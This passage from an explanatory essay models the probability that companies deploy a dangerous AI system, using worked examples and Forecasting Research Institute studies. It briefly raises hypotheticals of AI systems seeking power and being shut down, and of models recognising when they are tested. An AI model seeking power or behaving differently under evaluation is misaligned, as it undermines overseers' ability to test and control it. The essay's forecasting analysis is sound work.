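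It is also easy to find a pattern in so few cases. Suppose a coin toss decided whether a condition was present in each case. The chance that the condition would perfectly separate three successes from three failures, in either direction, is 1 in 32. Someone who considered 20 such conditions would have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that fitted perfectly. None of the conditions in the table fits perfectly, and someone who knew the outcomes less well might have filled in some entries differently.

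The nuclear record may make the danger look smaller than it was because, like the record of past unilateral acts, it leaves out the worst outcome. A full nuclear war in 1962 would have left far fewer people alive to record it as a failure.

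## Forecasting the decision separately from the danger

Six historical cases can't tell a forecaster how likely someone is to deploy a dangerous AI system. A forecaster who needs a number can still build one by separating the two ways restraint fails, underrating ruin and accepting it. For a system that really is dangerous,

P(deploy) = P(underrated) × P(deploy if underrated) + P(recognised) × P(deploy if recognised)

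P means probability. The people in charge either underrate the danger or recognise it, so P(underrated) and P(recognised) add up to 1.

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a company will underrate the danger of its system. The forecaster expects the company to deploy with a probability of 90 percent if it underrates the danger and 25 percent if it recognises it. The chance of deployment is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.51, or 51 percent. A second forecaster, who relies on the argument from ruin, might say 5 percent, because they assume that the company will recognise the danger and that recognition nearly always stops deployment. The two forecasters can agree completely about what the system would do.

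These numbers are only illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 | 51% |
| Recognition always stops deployment | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 | 36% |
| The company always recognises the danger | 1 × 0.25 | 25% |
| The company always recognises the danger and rarely deploys | 1 × 0.05 | 5% |
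| Recognition never stops deployment | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 | 96% |

In this example, about 70 percent of the chance of deployment comes from companies underrating the danger. Even if every company that saw the danger chose not to deploy, the chance of deployment would still be 36 percent.

### Several actors and repeated decisions

The 51 percent covers one decision by one actor. If three companies with the same probabilities decide independently, the chance that at least one deploys is 1 − 0.49³, or 88 percent. If they share their evidence, so that they either all underrate the danger or all recognise it, the chance is 0.4 × (1 − 0.1³) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.75³), or about 75 percent. Shared errors lower the chance of deployment here, as they do in the unilateralist's curse.

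A company that decides not to deploy a dangerous system can reconsider later. If it has a 5 percent chance of deploying at each quarterly review, and the reviews are independent, the chance that it deploys within three and a half years, or 14 reviews, is 51 percent. Real reviews aren't independent, since a company that refused for a good reason will probably refuse again unless something changes. It may also use the delay to make the system safer, in which case the later decision is about a less dangerous system. Anyone forecasting deployment therefore needs to state whose decisions the forecast covers and over what period.

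### What forecasters have asked about human response

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, produced the estimates already quoted for extinction from AI by 2100: 0.38 percent from superforecasters and 3 percent from AI experts. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few of them changed their minds.

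Nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the people who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. She adds that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group. This scoring can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes, such as too much faith in restraint.

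Forecasters in the tournament estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, so each estimate combined the danger and the decision in one number. Suppose one forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous and a 5 percent chance that anyone would deploy a dangerous system. Another sees a 1 percent chance of danger and a 50 percent chance of deployment. Both report 0.5 percent. If they then learn that a dangerous system has a 51 percent chance of being deployed, the first should raise the estimate to 5.1 percent and the second only to 0.51 percent.

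The teams' written reasons show that some low estimates depended on restraint. One team wrote that "a human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI". Others expected governments to regulate AI once it became a risk, or thought nobody would give it control of critical systems because the danger would be obvious. More worried participants replied that people would hand over control because AI was so efficient, and that one careless actor would be enough. But the tournament didn't ask for separate probabilities for these claims. A later survey asked how AGI arriving by 2070 would change people's estimates, and the superforecasters who answered went from 0.225 to 1 percent. Hadshar reports no similar question about restraint.

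The institute's follow-up study, which left the sceptics at 0.12 percent and the worried experts at 20 percent, came closer to separating the two questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks on the problem in April and May 2023. Each had a call with someone from the other side every two weeks, and both sides learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Their written disagreements were mostly about four things: how soon AI would become powerful enough, whether it would have goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and whether people would respond adequately.

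On the last point, one sceptic compared society to an immune system that reacts when something goes wrong. A worried participant answered that each company would accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of great wealth.

Participants in the study also estimated the chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other reason. The median was 20.4 percent among the sceptics and 4 percent among the worried participants. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90 percent likely by then. If we treat each median as one person's view, the sceptics expected wide deployment in about 77 percent of the cases where powerful AI exists, and the worried group in about 95 percent.

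Even if holding back from wide deployment removed all the danger, this difference would explain only a factor of about 1.2, while the groups' risk estimates differed by a factor of about 170. So the sceptics' optimism didn't come mainly from expecting companies to keep powerful AI out of use. They may have expected people to control it after deployment, but the study doesn't show how much of the gap that explains. A system can also be dangerous inside a company that never deploys it widely.

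Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited growing attention from officials and the public as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. These people were forecasting behaviour, but they relied on signs of concern because nobody had yet held back a system they believed could cause a catastrophe.

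### How the forecasts have done since

The tournament's AI questions that have resolved so far are about technical progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results on four of them, three on AI benchmarks and one on the mathematical olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent chance, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk.

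Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize.

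In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is on the panel and was more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. By his account, AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that month, less than a year after the panel's paper came out, though formal validation could take several years.

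Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a different survey, whose median forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath score was 40 percent. The actual score was 40.7 percent. The survey's one large miss was on a test of hacking ability, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

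Nearly all of this evidence is about AI's capabilities, so it is little help in predicting what people will do with AI. If progress keeps surprising forecasters, companies will have less time to notice a danger before they deploy. That is a reason to raise P(underrated), but it doesn't show whether a company that noticed the danger would stop.

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask about behaviour more directly. In June 2026, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel considered what might enable or block AGI. In the next round, the institute asked when a major government would restrict the release of a model. That question is about a decision, and people will be able to check the answer within years.

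### Past recklessness does not make deployment certain

The failure of the argument from ruin does not show that companies will deploy anything. Past releases are weak evidence for that conclusion, because nearly all of them involved dangers that the company considered small or under control. They are therefore little help in estimating P(deploy if recognised).

Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how much a forecast of the decision depends on which past cases count as similar. If someone has acted s times in n similar cases, and nothing else is known, the rule estimates the chance that they will act the next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has released 20 models out of 20 despite internal warnings, that is 21/22, or about 95 percent. But if the company thought 19 of those warnings were minor, only one case is relevant to a warning it takes seriously, and the estimate falls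 to 2/3. If no case is relevant, the estimate is 1/2, which only reflects ignorance.

The historical record doesn't support certainty either. The great powers that went to war in 1914 had settled the crisis of 1912–13 at a conference, and countries with nuclear weapons have fought several wars without using them. A forecaster who puts the probability of deployment at 100 percent also can't learn from cases of restraint. And if companies believe that deployment is certain, each has a stronger reason to deploy first.

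### Forecasts that change the decision

A forecast that dangerous AI will be deployed can affect the people who decide whether to deploy it. If they believe a warning and hold back, the disaster doesn't happen and the warning looks wrong. One sceptic in the follow-up study dismissed worries about AI by pointing to the "Y2K" problem, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, but governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Some countries that spent much less also had few failures, so it is hard to say how many failures the warnings prevented.

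Another sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, described a "warning paradox". His estimate was low partly because AI safety researchers' estimates were high, and he expected worried people to work on the problem. He added that their estimates might be high partly because his was low. If his optimism had led the researchers to work less on the problem, he would have had less reason to be optimistic.

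A forecaster can sometimes allow for a forecast's effect on the decision. Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of deploying if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast lower that chance by 4 points because regulators respond. Publishing 60 percent lowers the chance to 36 percent, so the forecast is too high. Publishing 43 percent lowers it to about 43 percent, so the forecast is right. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, as long as their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. But a forecaster who wants to prevent a deployment may care more about getting regulators to act than about being right.

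Expecting a race can instead start one. Two careful companies that distrust each other, as in the earlier example, could make either a forecast of restraint or a forecast of a race come true by believing it. The German generals' belief in 1914 that war with Russia was inevitable similarly helped bring about that war.

A wrong forecast of an act's danger can also make the act more likely. The Economist's *Optimism has made wars likelier and bloodier*, a review of Lawrence Freedman's history of predictions about war, describes how the hope of quick victory repeatedly made war attractive. After the First World War, some people expected tanks and aircraft to make wars short and decisive again. The next war lasted nearly six years, but the prediction had made starting it look more reasonable.

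A public warning that an AI system would be ruinous tends to give developers who believe it a reason to hold back, while a warning that their rivals will deploy it anyway gives them a reason to hurry. But evidence of danger can also attract developers by showing how powerful a system is, and a forecast of recklessness can persuade a government to step in. A forecaster can reduce the problem by publishing conditional forecasts, for example a 50 percent chance of deployment if nobody outside the company can block it and 20 percent if a regulator can. The forecast still holds if it leads the government to create such a regulator.

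### Scoring a forecast whose condition never occurs

P(deploy if recognised) is itself a conditional forecast, and it may never be tested, because companies might never recognise that they have a catastrophic system. In elementary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so two forecasters could then both claim to have been right, even if one had said every company would stop and the other had said none would.

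If the condition of a forecast is never met, the usual solution is to cancel the forecast, as a prediction market does when it refunds conditional bets. Forecasters still have a reason to be honest, because their answer counts only if the condition is met, but this no longer holds if they can influence whether it is met. A cancelled forecast isn't evidence of skill, so a forecaster shouldn't cite it as a success.

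Conditions work better if outsiders can observe them and they occur fairly often. It is hard to establish whether executives privately recognise a danger, and if they withhold a system, nobody may ever learn whether it was dangerous. A clearer question would be whether a company releases a model within a year of announcing that the model has reached the company's own highest danger level. OpenAI's Astra would be one such case, and OpenAI did release it within a year, though with added safeguards.

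With enough cases, a forecaster can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the company deployed and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. If companies deployed in 5 of 20 cases, someone who said 25 percent every time would score 0.19, compared with 0.23 for someone who always said 5 percent and 0.61 for someone who always said 90 percent. These cases would mostly involve smaller dangers, so using them to predict a decision about a catastrophic system assumes that companies treat smaller and catastrophic dangers similarly.

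Forecasters can also check whether their estimates are consistent before the outcome is known. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of an event that would lower that estimate to 6.2 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to about 29.7 percent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Someone who would stay at 25 percent in that case has inconsistent estimates.

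### Signs that should move each estimate

| Estimate | Should fall if | Should rise if |
|---|---|---|
| P(underrated) | Outside evaluators reach a company's published risk estimate from their own tests | Models often recognise tests, or new abilities arrive sooner than forecasters expected |
| P(deploy if underrated) | Someone who makes an independent assessment can veto deployment | A company can start internal use without a review |
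| P(deploy if recognised) | Inspectors confirm that rivals are holding back | A company drops a promise to pause, or a government sets a deadline for winning |
| Number of separate decisions | Only licensed developers can train the largest models | Thieves copy a leading model, or training becomes much cheaper |

A published risk estimate is useful only if its assumptions about people's behaviour are stated. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the survey of 272 experts described earlier, gives the chance of catastrophic outcomes "under current trajectories". That wording excludes any new response, including one the survey might provoke.

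The important details of a veto are who holds it, whether that person profits from deployment, and whether it applies before internal use. A veto held by the company's managers does little to protect against underrating the danger, because they may underrate it too.

Verified restraint by a rival matters much more than a promise of restraint. Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be racing or holding back. If the rival would promise restraint 90 percent of the time when holding back and 60 percent of the time when racing, a promise raises the company's confidence in the rival's restraint from 50 percent to only 60 percent. If inspectors would find an idle data centre 90 percent of the time when the rival is holding back and 10 percent of the time when it is racing, finding one raises that confidence from 50 percent to 90 percent.

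If independent tests halved P(underrated) to 0.2 in the original example, and verified restraint lowered P(deploy if recognised) to 0.1, the chance of deployment would fall from 51 to 26 percent. But careful companies may be the most willing to accept tests and inspections, so their restraint afterwards would partly reflect the caution they already had.

Some events are evidence about both the danger and the decision. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what people would think if, by 2030, developers tried to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power. Such a shutdown would show that developers sometimes stop, but it would also show that AI systems seek power, which many of the eleven sceptics had doubted. Nine of the eleven said it would make them more worried, and none said less. If it raised someone's estimate that a system is dangerous from 10 to 20 percent and lowered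 their estimate that it would be deployed from 51 to 25 percent, the product would stay at about 5 percent even though both estimates had changed a lot.
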